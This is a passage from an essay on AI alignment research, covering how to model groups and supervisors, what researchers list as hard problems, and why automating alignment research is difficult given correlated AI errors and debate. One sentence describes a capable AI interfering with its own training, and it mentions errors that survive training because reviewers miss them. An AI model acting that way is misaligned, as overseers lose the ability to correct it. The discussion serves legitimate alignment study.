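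In an online discussion of whether society or technology should come first, one participant suggested that solving alignment for governments and companies would help to solve it for AI. Another replied that the solutions probably wouldn't carry over, because human coalitions work through mechanisms inside human minds. We can roughly understand other people's minds because ours are similar, but an AI might think in ways that no person does. The first participant asked how anyone could know this when nobody has solved the problem for any kind of coalition, and added that an economy whose strongest members couldn't rewrite its rules in their own favour might teach us something useful, whether its members were people or AIs.

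Some evidence supports each position. Naming a safety lead often helped the AI teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, much as it might help a team of people. But those agents had learned from human writing, and an AI might lack the shame that helps keep human vote counters honest.

The four questions have less clear answers for groups than for supervisors. Even if researchers solved the rest of alignment, the union would still have to decide whose wishes count, but that is a question of fairness that a better model of the members wouldn't settle. The assistant would also still have to predict how members will react to events, although it could often ask them. The methods for modelling groups already belong to economics, political science and perhaps the mathematics of agents. As AI becomes more capable, it will probably keep getting better at describing common norms without special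 effort, though it may not foresee which speech will change members' minds. Researchers can make progress now, as they did with the Habermas Machine. Modelling groups therefore looks like several problems in existing fields, with no obvious need for a new field to unite them.

### What researchers list as hard

Recent lists of the hard problems in alignment mention people mainly as supervisors. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, Hubinger (2025) names two main difficulties, which are overseeing systems smarter than their overseers and making sure that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it also behaves well where nobody can check. He thought oversight was not yet a difficulty, because people could still understand what models were doing by reading a record of it. His list of research directions includes scalable oversight,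 looking inside models, and training them to report their own intentions honestly, but not learning what people value or modelling groups.

A LessWrong post from early 2026 reviewed the reasons for pessimism that Yudkowsky listed in 2022 and dropped the complexity of human values from the list. Its writer argued that language models have been better than people at answering questions about human values since about GPT-4, and that any danger of extinction comes from an AI that doesn't care whether people survive. An AI that cared but misunderstood some of our values could still cause suffering, but people could correct it if it let them. The claim that models outdo people is too strong when applied to individuals, as the digital twins showed, but more reasonable for values that nearly everyone shares.

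Another LessWrong post gives modelling people a larger role. Its writer looks for a single obstacle that blocks every approach to alignment, and starts from a solution that would work in principle, which is to scan a trustworthy person's brain and run the copy on a computer with extra time to think. The copy would share her preferences and act on them. Nobody can do this yet, so an AI has to learn to care about a person's preferences by interacting with her. The writer worries that a system must be quite capable before it can learn this, and that a system that capable could interfere with its own training. On this account the person is hard to specify, but the danger comes from the AI becoming capable before it has learned to care about her preferences.

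These lists record what alignment researchers think, and most of the people who write them have a background in machine learning. The lists may leave out the study of values because it isn't needed, or because their writers have never been trained in it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* gives some support to the second explanation. It starts with 576 papers that cited at least one of four influential papers, selects the 94 that dealt seriously with value alignment, and records what each assumed about values.

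The review found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in, and 91 per cent didn't specify which group of people they meant. Only 29 of the 94 papers stated how many people had rated the AI's answers. The review also describes a trend towards "alignment without humans", in which developers replace human raters with AI models because people are slow, expensive and unreliable.

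Some of this is unsurprising, because all four starting papers deal with training AI on human preferences and papers that cite them were likely to do the same. The review's finding that 53 per cent of papers treat values as static is weak, because the annotators agreed on that question only 51 per cent of the time. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.13, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed much more often on whether a paper specified whose values it referred to.

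So the review shows that many alignment researchers have neglected the question of what values are, but it can't show that the neglect does any harm. In one of the papers it quotes, OpenAI researchers explicitly assume that nobody has to settle the philosophy of values before aligning an automated researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe. If that's right, people could leave such questions until they had an AI to help with them.

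### Handing the work to AI

Many researchers hope that AI will eventually do most alignment research. If AI could do the part about people as well as the formal part, it would matter much less whether the two are separate problems. A proof checker can reject an AI's bad proofs, but much alignment research consists of what *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) calls "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", such as judging whether a body of evidence shows that a system is safe.

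The paper gives four reasons why people would miss more errors in an AI's research than in their colleagues'. Training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. The errors may not resemble human mistakes. People may be unable to assess some of the arguments. And AI researchers that share the same weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes.

The last reason is easy to underestimate. Suppose 101 reviewers vote on whether a safety argument is sound, each has a probability *p* of being right, and their errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right is

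$$\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{101-k}$$

If 101 independent reviewers are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If the reviewers are copies of one model that always err together, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time, but their unanimous vote looks very convincing. The forum version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* identifies this as a weakness of debate and similar methods, which have no good way of combining evidence that isn't independent. The other main hope is to train an AI on tasks that people can check and rely on its skill carrying over to tasks they can't. Researchers would have to predict whether the skill had carried over, since they couldn't measure it directly.

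Some research on supervisors should be fairly easy to automate. In an experiment on debate, the experimenters know the right answers, so a program can score whether a new procedure makes judges more accurate. An AI could design the experiment and analyse the results. But an experiment that needs 200 people for six weeks still takes six weeks to run, even if an AI can plan it in a minute. Simulated judges would be quicker, but groups of language models have overstated how much people agree, and a simulated judge might not share the human biases that the experiment is meant to find.

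The step from these experiments to real use is harder to automate. People want to use debate on questions whose answers nobody knows, and success on questions with known answers is only indirect evidence that it will work there. People have to decide whether that evidence is good enough, and if an AI has designed the procedure, they will be relying on the same human judgement that the procedure is supposed to correct. One alignment researcher warns that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes, which is itself a systematic error.

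Research on what a group wants would be even harder to automate, because there are often no known answers to check results against. An AI could run a thousand simulated ballots for the union and still not find out whether a ballot was the right way to decide.

Hubinger supports automating alignment research but argues that people should keep working on the hard parts themselves, partly because they have to align an automated researcher before they can trust it, and because they can't give it useful feedback on work they have never done. This applies equally to experiments on people. Researchers who have run debates with human judges, and seen a layperson believe the lying debater because of a simple misunderstanding, will be better at noticing when an automated experiment has missed a similar misunderstanding.
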